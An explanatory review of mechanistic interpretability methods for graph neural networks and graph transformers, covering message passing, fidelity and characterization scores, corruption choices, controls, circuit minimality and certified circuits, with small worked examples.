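# Mechanistic interpretability of graph neural networks and graph transformers

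## How graph networks compute and what a mechanistic explanation is

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. A molecule can be represented as a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and a body of scientific papers as a graph with an edge wherever one paper cites another. A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as input and predicts something about it, such as whether a molecule is toxic or which field a paper belongs to. *Everything is Connected* (Veličković, 2023) lists uses including predicting travel times in Google Maps, making recommendations at Pinterest and searching for new antibiotics. Graph transformers perform the same kinds of tasks using the architecture that underlies modern language models.

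Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained network's internal values and weights to work out what algorithm the network carries out. Researchers developed its methods first on image models and then on language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still lists transferring these methods beyond transformers as an open problem.

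Each node comes with a list of numbers, its node attributes. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) describes Cora, a standard test set in which the nodes are 2,708 papers and the edges are 5,429 citations. Each paper has 1,433 attributes that record which words it contains, and the network has to sort the papers into seven classes. Many papers on GNNs call node attributes "node features", but "feature" has another meaning in interpretability.

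### Message passing

A GNN keeps a list of numbers for every node, the node's state, and starts it off at the node's attributes. Each layer then updates all the states at once. If $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the state of node $i$ after $\ell$ layers and $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, the update is

$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \phi\Big(h_i^{(\ell)},\ \bigoplus_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \psi\big(h_i^{(\ell)}, h_j^{(\ell)}\big)\Big).$$

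The function $\psi$ computes a message for node $i$ from that node's state and one neighbour's state. The operator $\bigoplus$ pools the messages in a way that ignores their order, such as a sum, a mean or a maximum. The function $\phi$ combines the pooled message with the node's old state. Both functions are usually small neural networks, and a layer uses the same two at every node. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) shows that at least eight earlier models fit this scheme. It also describes a final "readout" step, which pools the node states when the prediction concerns the whole graph.

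Three versions come up again and again, and they differ mainly in how they pool.

- The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, adds up the states of a node and its neighbours with fixed weights $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d$ is a node's number of neighbours plus one.
- The graph isomorphism network (GIN) of Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, takes a plain sum over the neighbours, adds the node's own state times $1+\epsilon$, and passes the result through a small network.
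- The graph attention network (GAT) of Veličković and colleagues also takes a weighted sum, but it computes the weights from the states themselves.

The choice of pooling limits what a state can contain. Suppose one atom has a carbon and an oxygen as neighbours, and another has two of each. The mean is the same for both because the proportions are equal, and the maximum is also the same, but the sum differs. Xu and colleagues proved that sums combined with suitable functions can keep the full count of each kind of neighbour. Anyone who claims that a mean-pooling layer counts carbons should therefore explain where the count comes from.

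As a small example, suppose four nodes are connected in a row, 1–2–3–4, and start with the values (1, 0, 0, 0). Each layer adds the sum of a node's neighbours' values to the node's own value, which is GIN with $\epsilon = 0$ and the small network left out. After one layer the values are (1, 1, 0, 0), and after two they are (2, 2, 1, 0).

After two layers, node 4 still holds 0, and no change to node 1 could alter that, because information moves one edge per layer and the two nodes are three edges apart. A third layer gives (4, 5, 3, 1), and node 1 now affects node 4. In general, a node's state after $L$ layers depends only on nodes at most $L$ edges away. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) states the conditions for a single layer: each message may depend only on the two nodes at its ends, and each update only on its own node.

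Half of the 2 at node 1 stayed there through both layers, and the other half went to node 2 and came back. A state is therefore a mixture of everything that arrived by every route, and the number alone is not enough to identify the routes.

GCN departs slightly from the distance rule because its weights depend on node degrees. After two layers, the state of node 1 depends on the degree of node 3 (as long as node 3 has a non-zero starting value). Deleting the edge between nodes 3 and 4 therefore changes node 1's state, although node 4's attributes cannot reach node 1. As a result, edge-deletion experiments can make a distant edge appear to carry a message.

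### Transformers as message passing on a complete graph

In a transformer, the items that exchange information are tokens: words or word pieces in a language model, usually nodes in a graph transformer. The exchange happens through self-attention. Each node $i$ computes three vectors from its state with learned matrices: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The layer then computes

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}, \qquad \tilde h_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j ,$$

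where both sums run over all the nodes. (In practice the dot product also gets divided by a constant.) The attention weight $w_{ij}$ is the share that node $j$ receives in the sum that updates node $i$, and the shares for each $i$ add up to one. A layer usually runs several such computations side by side, called heads, each with its own matrices. A small network then processes each node's result separately.

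Self-attention is message passing with every node as a neighbour of every other. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, shows this by treating $w_{ij} v_j$ as the message from $j$ to $i$ and the sum as the pooling. *X-LogSMask* (2026) states the same correspondence as a theorem. In this version, the message is not a function of only two states, as $\psi$ should be, because the denominator of $w_{ij}$ includes all the other nodes. Self-attention fits the definition exactly if $j$ instead sends the pair $\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)\,v_j$ and $\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)$, the pooling sums each part, and the update divides the first total by the second.

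Conversely, a transformer layer becomes an attentional GNN if both sums are restricted to a node's neighbours (and usually the node itself). El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) used this in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* to run four kinds of model, from GCN-like to fully connected, through one standard transformer module, changing little besides the attention mask or bias. The restricted layer closely but not exactly matches the original GAT, because GAT scores a pair of nodes with a one-layer network instead of a dot product.

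The row of four nodes shows how much the restriction matters. Suppose that all the scores are equal and the values are again (1, 0, 0, 0). With unrestricted attention, every node averages all four values, so after one layer each holds 0.25. Information from node 1 has already reached node 4, and the edges had no effect on the result. With attention restricted to neighbours and self, the result is (1/2, 1/3, 0, 0), and information again travels at most one edge per layer.

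Navuluru and colleagues distinguish where a layer moves information from what it moves. In attention, the weights $w_{ij}$ determine where information moves and the values $v_j$ determine what moves. A node with a large attention weight therefore contributes almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero.

### How a graph transformer gets its edges

Since plain self-attention ignores the edges, the designer has to put them in somewhere. Stoll, Müller and Morris (2025), in *Generalizable Insights for Graph Transformers in Theory and Practice*, write attention with an added matrix of biases $B$, one number for each pair of nodes:

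$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d} + B\right)V ,$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all the nodes, $d$ is the length of a state, and softmax is the exponential-and-divide step from before. Setting $B_{ij}=0$ for neighbours and $-\infty$ for everyone else gives the mask. A softer option is a distance bias, in which $B_{ij}$ depends on the number of edges on the shortest path from $i$ to $j$. Graphormer, a graph transformer from 2021, learns one such number for each distance, as *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs* (2026) describes. El and colleagues fixed the bias at one divided by the distance, so their model is a relative of Graphormer and not a copy.

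Positional encodings are numbers that describe a node's place in the graph. An absolute encoding goes into the node's starting state. One popular choice is the probability that a random walk starting at the node is back there after a given number of steps. Another uses the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the edges. A relative encoding describes a pair of nodes and goes into $B$. The designer can also make each edge a token that exchanges information with the node tokens. Stoll and colleagues support this too, and give the edge tokens absolute encodings.

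These choices matter for interpretation because removing an edge is a different experiment in each design. The table shows how deleting the edge between 2 and 3 affects the row of nodes 1–2–3–4.

| How the edges enter | What the deletion changes |
|---|---|
| Mask | Nodes 2 and 3 no longer attend to each other, and their other attention weights grow to fill the gap |
| Distance bias | The bias changes for four of the six pairs of nodes |
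| Absolute encoding (two-step return probability) | The starting state changes at all four nodes; at node 1 the probability goes from 1/2 to 1 |
| Edge tokens | One of seven tokens disappears, and any encodings on the others change too |

The effect of deleting an edge stays local to that edge only when the mask is used. An encoding built from Laplacian eigenvectors also puts information about the whole graph into the node states before the first layer, so the number of layers no longer limits what a node's state can depend on.

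### Which input mattered, and how the network used it

An explanation of a prediction can identify which parts of the input mattered, such as certain atoms or a citation, or it can describe how the network turned the input into the output. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) draws a similar line between "why" questions about outputs and "how" questions about inner workings, and places mechanistic interpretability on the "how" side. Most of the older work on explaining GNNs identifies which parts of the input mattered. GNNExplainer, for example, searches for a small set of edges and attributes that preserves the prediction. Researchers grade such explanations with fidelity scores, which measure how the output changes when they remove the chosen part or keep only that part.

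A correct explanation of which parts of the input matter can still fail to identify the algorithm. Suppose we replace the sum rule in the earlier row of nodes with a max rule, which gives each node the largest of its own value and its neighbours' values. From (1, 0, 0, 0), two layers of the max rule give (1, 1, 1, 0). Node 3 ends up at 1 under both rules. In both cases the 1 comes from node 1 along the edges 1–2 and 2–3, and deleting either edge reduces it to 0, so an input explanation for node 3 would be identical for the two networks. But the sum network counts routes, while the max network checks whether a marked node is within reach. If node 4 also starts at 1, the sum rule gives node 3 the value 3, and the max rule still gives 1.

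To tell such networks apart, researchers need to look inside them, and they describe what they find in terms of neurons, features and circuits. A neuron is a single coordinate of a hidden layer. A feature is a direction in that layer that represents a property of the input, such as "this atom sits in a ring", and it may be spread over many neurons. Features often don't correspond to single neurons, partly because of superposition, in which a layer holds more features than it has neurons, along directions that are not quite at right angles to each other. A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that researchers claim is responsible for a particular behaviour.

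A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's hidden states. If it succeeds, the hidden states contain information about that property, but the network may not use it. Barez and colleagues urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of such information.

Interventions give more direct evidence of what a network uses. Ablation removes or overwrites a component to see what changes. The crudest form sets a value to zero, which can disturb a network in ways its normal inputs never do, so many researchers substitute an average value. Activation patching is more selective. It takes an internal value from the run on one input and inserts it into the run on another.

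The row of nodes under the sum rule gives an example. The clean input is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the corrupted input is all zeros, so the corrupted run stays at zero. We then copy node 2's clean value after layer one, which is 1, into the corrupted run. The second layer turns (0, 1, 0, 0) into (1, 1, 1, 0), compared with (2, 2, 1, 0) in the clean run. Node 3 recovers its full value, so everything it received from node 1 went through node 2. Node 1 recovers only half of its value, because the other half stayed at node 1 through both layers.

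Patching every connection this way takes one run of the network per connection. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once, with two forward runs and one backward run. The estimate is a linear approximation, so it can be inaccurate where the network's response is nonlinear.

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes, which is hard to establish. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka cite toy-model experiments in which more than one interpretation fitted the same circuit, and they describe the lack of agreed measures of faithfulness as one of the field's main problems.

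### What is peculiar to graphs

Words in a sentence have an order. Nodes in a graph do not, and the numbers 1 to 4 in the example were only labels. A GNN respects this by design: if $P$ is a matrix that reshuffles the nodes, $X$ holds the attributes and $A$ records the edges, then the network $F$ satisfies $F(PX, PAP^\top) = P\,F(X,A)$. Reshuffle the input and the outputs come out reshuffled in the same way. (Some Laplacian encodings break the rule, as Stoll and colleagues note, so a graph transformer that uses them may treat two numberings of one molecule differently.)

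A researcher who studies a language model can write a hundred sentences with a name always in the third position and compare that position across all of them. Node 3 can't be compared across a hundred molecules in the same way, because the numbering of nodes is arbitrary. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for finding circuits in GNNs, avoids this problem by keeping each graph's nodes and edges and corrupting only the numbers attached to them, so that every node in the clean run has a counterpart in the corrupted one.

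A layer shares its weights across nodes, applying the same functions at each one, so each neuron has one value per node. A layer of 64 neurons on a molecule of 20 atoms produces 1,280 values, and a single neuron may need a different explanation at each atom. Language models also reuse their weights at every token, but researchers usually care about one output, the next word. To get one score for each connection in a graph network, He and colleagues average its scores over the nodes. This is practical, but a connection that raises the output at some nodes and lowers it at others can have an average score of zero.

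The last peculiarity is that "graph" can mean two things, which are easily confused. The input graph is the data, with its nodes and edges. The model graph is a diagram of the network's components, with a connection from one to another wherever the output of the first feeds into the second. A circuit is a part of the model graph, while an explanation from GNNExplainer is a part of the input graph. The two graphs can differ greatly in size. One small GNN that He and colleagues examined has 18,240 connections in its model graph, but its training graphs had at most six nodes.

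The literature often uses "computation graph" for the model graph, but *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) uses it for the message passing behind one node's prediction, unrolled layer by layer. With two layers, the diagram for node 3 in the row has eight entries: node 3 at the top, nodes 2, 3 and 4 below it, and all four nodes at the bottom. The entries are all copies of input nodes, so the diagram contains no neurons.

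Some work combines the two kinds of graph. Tan, Maynard and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, train a GNN to find circuits in transformers, so the transformer's model graph is the GNN's input graph. They also adapt PGExplainer, which was built to find important edges in input data, to find these circuits. In such a paper, "the important subgraph" could refer to either kind of graph, so the reader has to check which network it belongs to.

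## Deciding how an explanation will be tested

The usual way to test an explanation is to remove the part it names, which may be a few bonds in a molecule or a circuit inside the network, and see whether the network's predictions change. The same explanation can pass or fail depending on choices that are easy to overlook, such as what counts as a change and what replaces the removed part. Researchers should make these choices before looking inside the network, or they may adjust the test until a favoured explanation passes.

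### Fidelity and the characterization score

In 2022, Amara, Ying and colleagues, in *GraphFramEx*, proposed a way of combining two fidelity scores into one. Let $f(G)$ be the class a network predicts for graph $G$, let $S$ be the part that the explanation names, and let $G \setminus S$ be what remains without it. Over $N$ predictions, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{fid}_+ = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(G_i \setminus S_i) = f(G_i)\big], \qquad \mathrm{fid}_- = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(S_i) = f(G_i)\big],$$

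where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Positive fidelity, $\mathrm{fid}_+$, is the share of predictions that change when the part is removed. A high value means that the part is necessary. Negative fidelity, $\mathrm{fid}_-$, is the share that change when only the part is kept, so a low value means that the part is sufficient. The characterization score combines them:

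$$\mathrm{char} = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\mathrm{fid}_+} + \dfrac{w_-}{1-\mathrm{fid}_-}}.$$

With equal weights $w_+$ and $w_-$, the characterization score is the harmonic mean of $\mathrm{fid}_+$ and $1-\mathrm{fid}_-$. If removing the part changes 80 of 100 predictions and keeping only the part changes 10, the score is the harmonic mean of 0.8 and 0.9, or about 0.85. A harmonic mean is low whenever either number is low. If removing the part and keeping only the part both change every prediction, the score is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5.

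The documentation for PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library, gives the same formula under *torch_geometric.explain.metric.characterization_score*. Some papers misstate the fidelity scores. The MINAR paper, by He and colleagues, applies them to circuits, but its printed formula has "not equal" where it needs "equal", so it gives the share of predictions that stay the same. In the example above, this would change 0.85 to 0.13. The error is probably a misprint, since the paper's combined score and figure captions use the normal meaning. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) says positive fidelity measures how well the important part preserves the prediction, which is what negative fidelity measures. Swapping the two scores to match that wording would also give 0.13. It helps to check a paper's convention before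 comparing its numbers with those from other papers.

Some versions of fidelity use the true label instead of the network's original prediction. Suppose the network misclassifies a molecule, and removing the part corrects the mistake. The formulas above count this as a change, while a version based on true labels counts it as minus one because accuracy has gone up. For mechanistic work, the network's own prediction is the better reference, because the aim is to explain what the network does, including its mistakes.

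Researchers can also measure the change in the predicted probability, as *GInX-Eval* (2023) describes. If removal lowers the probability of the predicted class from 0.99 to 0.51, the prediction stays the same but its probability drops by 0.48. Some networks output a number, such as a distance, instead of a class. For one such network, He and colleagues compared the error when only the circuit was kept with the error when the circuit was removed.

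None of these scores penalizes size, so an explanation consisting of the whole input graph gets a perfect score. Researchers therefore have to fix a size limit in advance. Amara and colleagues describe three ways to do this. Keeping a fixed percentage of the edges gives larger explanations on larger graphs. Keeping every edge whose importance exceeds a threshold gives explanations whose size depends on the method, because some methods assign higher importance scores than others. Keeping a fixed number of edges makes methods easiest to compare, and Amara and colleagues kept ten edges when ranking methods on real datasets.

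Even a correct explanation can score badly if more than one part of the input is enough to produce the network's prediction. Suppose a network labels a molecule mutagenic (liable to damage DNA) whenever it contains a nitro group (a nitrogen bonded to two oxygens). If a molecule has two nitro groups, either alone is sufficient for the label, so removing only one changes nothing. An explanation that names one group therefore scores 0 on this molecule, but an explanation that names both groups passes both tests.

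*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that, for some tasks, a minimal subgraph that identifies the class has zero faithfulness. Its measure of faithfulness is also a harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, but it averages over many random changes to the graph. Given this result, researchers have to decide whether they want the smallest sufficient reason or all of the reasons.

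### When removal itself changes the prediction

A graph with parts missing may be unlike any graph the network was trained on. The network's prediction can change for that reason alone, whether or not the missing parts mattered. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem.

Suppose a network gives each molecule the score

$$s = 3n + 0.2\,b - 5,$$

where $n$ is 1 if the molecule contains an intact nitro group and 0 if not, and $b$ is the number of bonds. It predicts "mutagenic" if $s$ is positive. Every training molecule has between 18 and 22 bonds. Those with a nitro group score at least 1.6 and those without score at most −0.6, so on these molecules the nitro group alone decides the prediction.

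In a molecule with a nitro group and 20 bonds, the correct explanation is the group's two bonds. Keeping only those gives 3 + 0.4 − 5 = −1.6, so the prediction changes and the correct explanation looks insufficient. A wrong explanation might consist of 11 bonds elsewhere in the molecule. Removing them leaves the nitro group intact but gives 3 + 1.8 − 5 = −0.2, so the prediction also changes and these bonds look necessary. Both explanations have $\mathrm{fid}_+ = 1$ and $\mathrm{fid}_- = 1$, so the test doesn't distinguish the correct one from the wrong one.

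Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, make the same point about MUTAG, a standard dataset of molecules. The accepted explanation there is also a nitro group, which has only two edges and is much smaller than the molecules. A low error rate shows that a network is reliable on typical graphs, but not that it is reliable on a fragment so unlike them.

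They correct this by removing fewer edges. For positive fidelity, they delete each edge of the explanation with probability $\alpha_1$. For negative fidelity, they keep the whole explanation and keep each edge outside it with probability $\alpha_2$. They average the results over many repetitions. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the ordinary scores. Their experiments used $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, so each test graph stayed close to the original.

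With those settings, the nitro group in the example loses at least one of its two bonds 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²). The scores become:

| Explanation | Ordinary $\mathrm{fid}_+$ | Ordinary $\mathrm{fid}_-$ | Robust $\mathrm{fid}_+$ | Robust $\mathrm{fid}_-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nitro group's two bonds | 1 | 1 | 0.19 | about 0 |
| Eleven other bonds | 1 | 1 | about 0 | 0.19 |

The robust scores separate the two explanations, but a correct, fully necessary explanation has a robust positive fidelity of only 0.19. Robust scores are therefore useful for ranking explanations of the same network, but they don't measure the share of predictions that depend on a part.

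Zheng and colleagues checked the correction on explanations whose quality they already knew. They used MUTAG and three synthetic datasets in which the label depends on a planted pattern, or motif, such as a cycle. To make the explanations, they started from the motif, removed some of its edges and added unrelated ones, at rates of up to 90%. They then computed the rank correlation between each fidelity score and the explanation's distance from the motif. The ideal correlation is −1 for positive fidelity and +1 for negative fidelity.

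| Network and dataset | Ordinary $\mathrm{fid}_+$ | Robust $\mathrm{fid}_+$ | Ordinary $\mathrm{fid}_-$ | Robust $\mathrm{fid}_-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| GCN, BA-2motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.20 | −1.00 | −0.23 | 1.00 |
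| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| GIN, BA-2motifs | −0.84 | −1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The ordinary scores did well in some cases and were useless or backwards in others. The robust scores were almost perfect in seven of the eight cases. In the remaining case, GIN on Tree-Grid, every score ranked the explanations in exactly reverse order. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN generalizes poorly on this task.

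Another possibility is that the network doesn't use the planted motif. The experiment assumes it does, but Amara and colleagues strongly question that assumption, because people choose the motif when they label the data and the network may rely on something else. If the GIN had learned to use other edges, a faithful explanation would score poorly by this standard. We can't tell from the correlations which account is right.

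The later paper *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) points out two faults in the robust scores. A network may be unreliable even after a small change, and removing a fixed fraction of a large explanation can still remove a lot. ROAR, an older remedy developed for images, retrains the network on inputs with the explained parts removed. This can leak information, because the shape of the removed region may reveal the class.

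F-Fidelity instead fine-tunes a copy of the network on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fraction $\beta$ of the whole, and never removes more than that during the test. For example, if an input has 100 elements and $\beta$ is 0.1, the test removes at most 10 elements, even if removing half of a 40-element explanation would otherwise take out 20.

The results on images were better, though uneven. The researchers added increasing noise to explanations from the Grad-CAM method and tested whether positive fidelity ranked them correctly, with a correlation of −1 again the ideal. On the CIFAR-100 image dataset, the correlation was 0.81 for ordinary fidelity, 0.99 for ROAR, 0.20 for robust fidelity and −0.60 for F-Fidelity. The other experiments used images, time series and text, but no graphs.

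Fine-tuning also means testing a modified copy of the network, in which a circuit found in the original may have changed. This problem matters more in mechanistic work.

### Choosing what replaces the missing part

Removing part of a network means replacing its values with others, even if those are zeros. Zeros can disturb a network in ways that normal inputs don't. Averages and values sampled from other inputs are more realistic, but they test the circuit only against the particular values chosen, as Hadad, Katz and Bassan point out in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). With graphs, the researcher also has to choose whether to change the attributes, the edges or both.

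| Corruption | What it can reveal | What it can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Setting an internal value to zero | Whether the output depends on that value | The change may come from zero being unusual |
| Substituting an average | Whether the output depends on how the value varies | The average may be a value that never occurs |
| Overwriting attributes and keeping the edges | How the network uses the attributes | Any response to the edges alone |
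| Resampling from another graph | Whether this graph's particular value matters | The result depends on which graph and node supply the new value |
| Deleting or rewiring edges | How the network responds to the edges | Degrees and positional encodings may change too |

Replacing a neuron's activation with its average can give the rest of the network a value it has never received. For example, a neuron that is 0 on half the graphs and 10 on the others has an average of 5. Resampling would insert a 0 or a 10 instead, but nodes in different graphs don't correspond, so the inserted values may be unrealistic in combination even if each one is realistic.

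The corruption that He and colleagues use changes only the numbers attached to a graph, which avoids the matching problem. Their main example is a network that computes the shortest distance from a source node. In its clean input, the source has the value 0 and every other node has 1,000. The corrupted input swaps these values and sets the length of every edge to zero. The edges stay in place, so messages still travel along the same routes.

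This design can't isolate a response to the edges. Suppose one neuron counts a node's neighbours. A GNN can do this without using the attributes, by having every neighbour send a constant message of 1 and adding up the messages. In the row of nodes 1–2–3–4 from the previous section, the neuron's values are 1, 2, 2 and 1, and overwriting the attributes doesn't change them. Attribution patching multiplies a gradient by the difference between the neuron's clean and corrupted values. That difference is zero at every node, so every connection out of the neuron scores zero, even if the prediction depends entirely on the count.

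The problem arises in two of the tasks that He and colleagues study, which are to find the nodes and the edges whose removal would disconnect the graph. The right answers depend only on the edges, but the corruption removes only a number that gives each node's position in a list. He and colleagues note that one could change the edges instead, particularly for such tasks, but did not test this.

Rewiring is one way to do it. If we replace the edges 1–2 and 3–4 with 1–3 and 2–4, the row becomes 1–3–2–4, but every node keeps its attributes and its number of neighbours. Any difference in the result must therefore come from which nodes are connected. Under the sum rule from the previous section, the starting values (1, 0, 0, 0) give (2, 2, 1, 0) after two layers in the original graph and (2, 1, 2, 0) in the rewired one. The neighbour-counting neuron would still score zero because each node has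 as many neighbours as before, so finding it requires adding or deleting edges.

Rewiring can also produce out-of-distribution inputs, such as chemically impossible molecules. In a graph transformer with positional encodings, it can change the nodes' starting states, so the researcher has to hold the encodings fixed to find out whether the effect comes through them or through the attention mask. No single corruption can test every claim, but a claim that a circuit responds to edges needs at least one test that changes the edges while keeping the attributes fixed.

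### Controls

A good score means little without a comparison, and one useful control is to repeat the analysis on a network with random, untrained weights. This matters for GNNs because message passing mixes information from neighbours even without training. Suppose that every node in the row starts with the attribute 1. One layer of the sum rule gives 2, 3, 3 and 2, which is each node's number of neighbours plus one. Multiplying these by a random non-zero weight keeps the information, so a probe could read the number of neighbours perfectly from an untrained network. To credit training with a feature, researchers have to show that the trained network represents it better than the untrained one, or uses it in a way that the untrained one doesn't.

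An explanation method can also be compared with a baseline that uses no information about the model. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) compared established methods with random importance scores for edges. Most methods did better than random on most datasets, but a few did worse.

Amara and colleagues used a stronger baseline, personalized PageRank, which ranks parts of a graph by how easily a random walk from the target node reaches them. It doesn't use the trained network at all, yet it outperformed every other method on the synthetic datasets with planted motifs, so success on those datasets doesn't show that a method reveals anything about the network. Gradient-based methods did better on tasks with more complex graph structure.

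For circuits, the simplest baseline is to rank connections by the size of their weights. When He and colleagues tried this on their shortest-path network, it found the same ten-connection circuit as the more elaborate patching methods. Training had pushed unneeded weights towards zero, which may be why the ranking worked so well. On a larger network trained for seven tasks, it generally did worse than the other methods. It also gives the same circuit for every task, because the weights don't depend on the input.

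Retraining a model with different random seeds shows which parts of an explanation are specific to one run. He et al. retrained theirs four more times and found circuits that computed the same function with different neurons, so a claim about the algorithm held across runs, but a claim about a particular neuron, such as neuron 58, would not have.

Graphs of unseen sizes are another good test, because an explanation may describe a mechanism that works only on small graphs. The shortest-path network was trained on graphs of at most six nodes, and the test graphs had up to 200. A faithful circuit has to match the network's outputs even when they are wrong, so it should fail on larger graphs if the network does.

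Finally, researchers can try a method on a task with a known algorithm. Shortest paths are a good choice because the standard algorithm, Bellman–Ford, has the same structure as message passing. Each node repeatedly takes the minimum, over its neighbours, of the neighbour's distance plus the length of the connecting edge. Theorists had also already predicted how small the circuit could be, so He and colleagues had a prediction to check against.

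A network does not necessarily use the standard algorithm for its task. One network, trained to compute each node's distance and whether the node was reachable, derived reachability from the distance instead of using the standard reachability algorithm. Its perfect test accuracy did not reveal this shortcut.

### More than one circuit can pass

A circuit may pass every test above and still be one of several that would have passed. Hadad and colleagues give a small example with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. Six components compute

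$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0,$$

where $\oplus$ is exclusive or, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six with $\oplus$. Most of the terms cancel, and the output is always $x_2$.

The component $v_1$ alone reproduces this output. So does the pair $v_2$ and $v_4$, since $x_1 \oplus x_1 \oplus x_2 = x_2$. The two circuits share no components and describe different computations, because the first copies $x_2$ and the second recovers it from a mixture.

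Fidelity scores are the same for both circuits. Keeping only either circuit preserves every output, so $\mathrm{fid}_-$ is 0 for both. Removing either one leaves components that cancel to 0, which is the wrong output for the two of the four inputs where $x_2$ is 1, so $\mathrm{fid}_+$ is 0.5 for both. Both have a characterization score of 0.67.

It is tempting to prefer the smallest circuit, but "smallest" can have several meanings, and Hadad and colleagues distinguish four:

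- A quasi-minimal circuit contains at least one component that it can't do without. The set $v_1$ to $v_5$ qualifies because of $v_1$, although the other four components are superfluous.
- In a locally minimal circuit, removing any single component breaks the match with the network. The set $v_1, v_2, v_3$ qualifies, even though removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together would do no harm.
- A subset-minimal circuit stays faithful under no removal at all, whether of one component or several. The pair $v_2, v_4$ qualifies.
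- A cardinally minimal circuit is the smallest of all the faithful circuits, which here is $v_1$.

Stronger guarantees require more tests. In the search that guarantees local minimality, the number of tests grows with the square of the number of components. For the 18,240 connections of the shortest-path network, the square is about 333 million. Even the smallest circuit may be an incomplete explanation, because in the example all of $v_1$ to $v_5$ are active when the network runs.

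A related problem in larger networks is that the circuit a method finds can depend on the examples used to find it. The evidence comes mostly from language and vision models. According to *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026), circuits in a transformer changed markedly when Méloux et al. (2025) paraphrased the prompts that defined the behaviour. They found the circuits with EAP-IG, a form of attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps between the corrupted and clean inputs. He et al. use the same method on GNNs.

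Anani and colleagues also cite two studies from 2024. Miller and colleagues found that common measures of circuit faithfulness were sensitive to details of the evaluation. Friedman and colleagues found that explanations could look faithful on the data used to find them but fail on other data.

Graph networks are probably affected too, but the size of the effect could differ. The repeated training runs by He and colleagues don't measure it, because each run changed the network. A direct test would keep the network fixed, run the search on different sets of probing graphs and compare the circuits.

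### Attempts at guarantees

Two papers from 2026 try to replace spot checks with guarantees. Anani and colleagues address the dependence on examples. Their procedure takes the set of examples, deletes each one with probability $p$ and runs any circuit-finding method on the rest. After many repetitions, it keeps the components that appeared in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, rejects those that were absent from more than a share $\tau$, and makes no decision about the others. The guarantee covers up to $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

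$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down.

A changed example can affect a run only if it survives the random deletion. All $r$ changed examples are deleted with probability $p^r$, so the changes can shift a component's share of the votes by at most $1-p^r$. A component that started above $\tau$ keeps its majority as long as $\tau - (1-p^r)$ is at least one half, and solving for $r$ gives the formula. With $\tau = 0.95$, the guarantee covers five changes when $p = 0.9$ and none when $p = 0.5$. Guarding against more changes therefore requires running each search on a smaller fraction of the data, which is only a tenth when $p = 0.9$. The guarantee is also statistical, because the procedure estimates the shares from a finite number of runs.

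Anani and colleagues tested the procedure on two families of image models and on the language model GPT-2. Their circuits were up to 56% more accurate than the usual ones on unfamiliar kinds of images and used up to 41% fewer neurons. On language tasks, they used up to 80% fewer connections and were at least as accurate.

A method can also be stable without being correct. Ranking connections by weight size ignores the examples, so it would pass this test perfectly even if it returned the wrong circuit.

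A circuit may also match the network on the inputs tested but differ on others close by. To check for this, Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and use verification software to prove that the two outputs stay within a chosen tolerance for every input in a small region. A second version covers a range of values for the removed components, rather than a single choice such as zero or an average. In their experiments on vision models, circuits from the usual sampling-based methods could stop matching the network after extremely small changes to the input.

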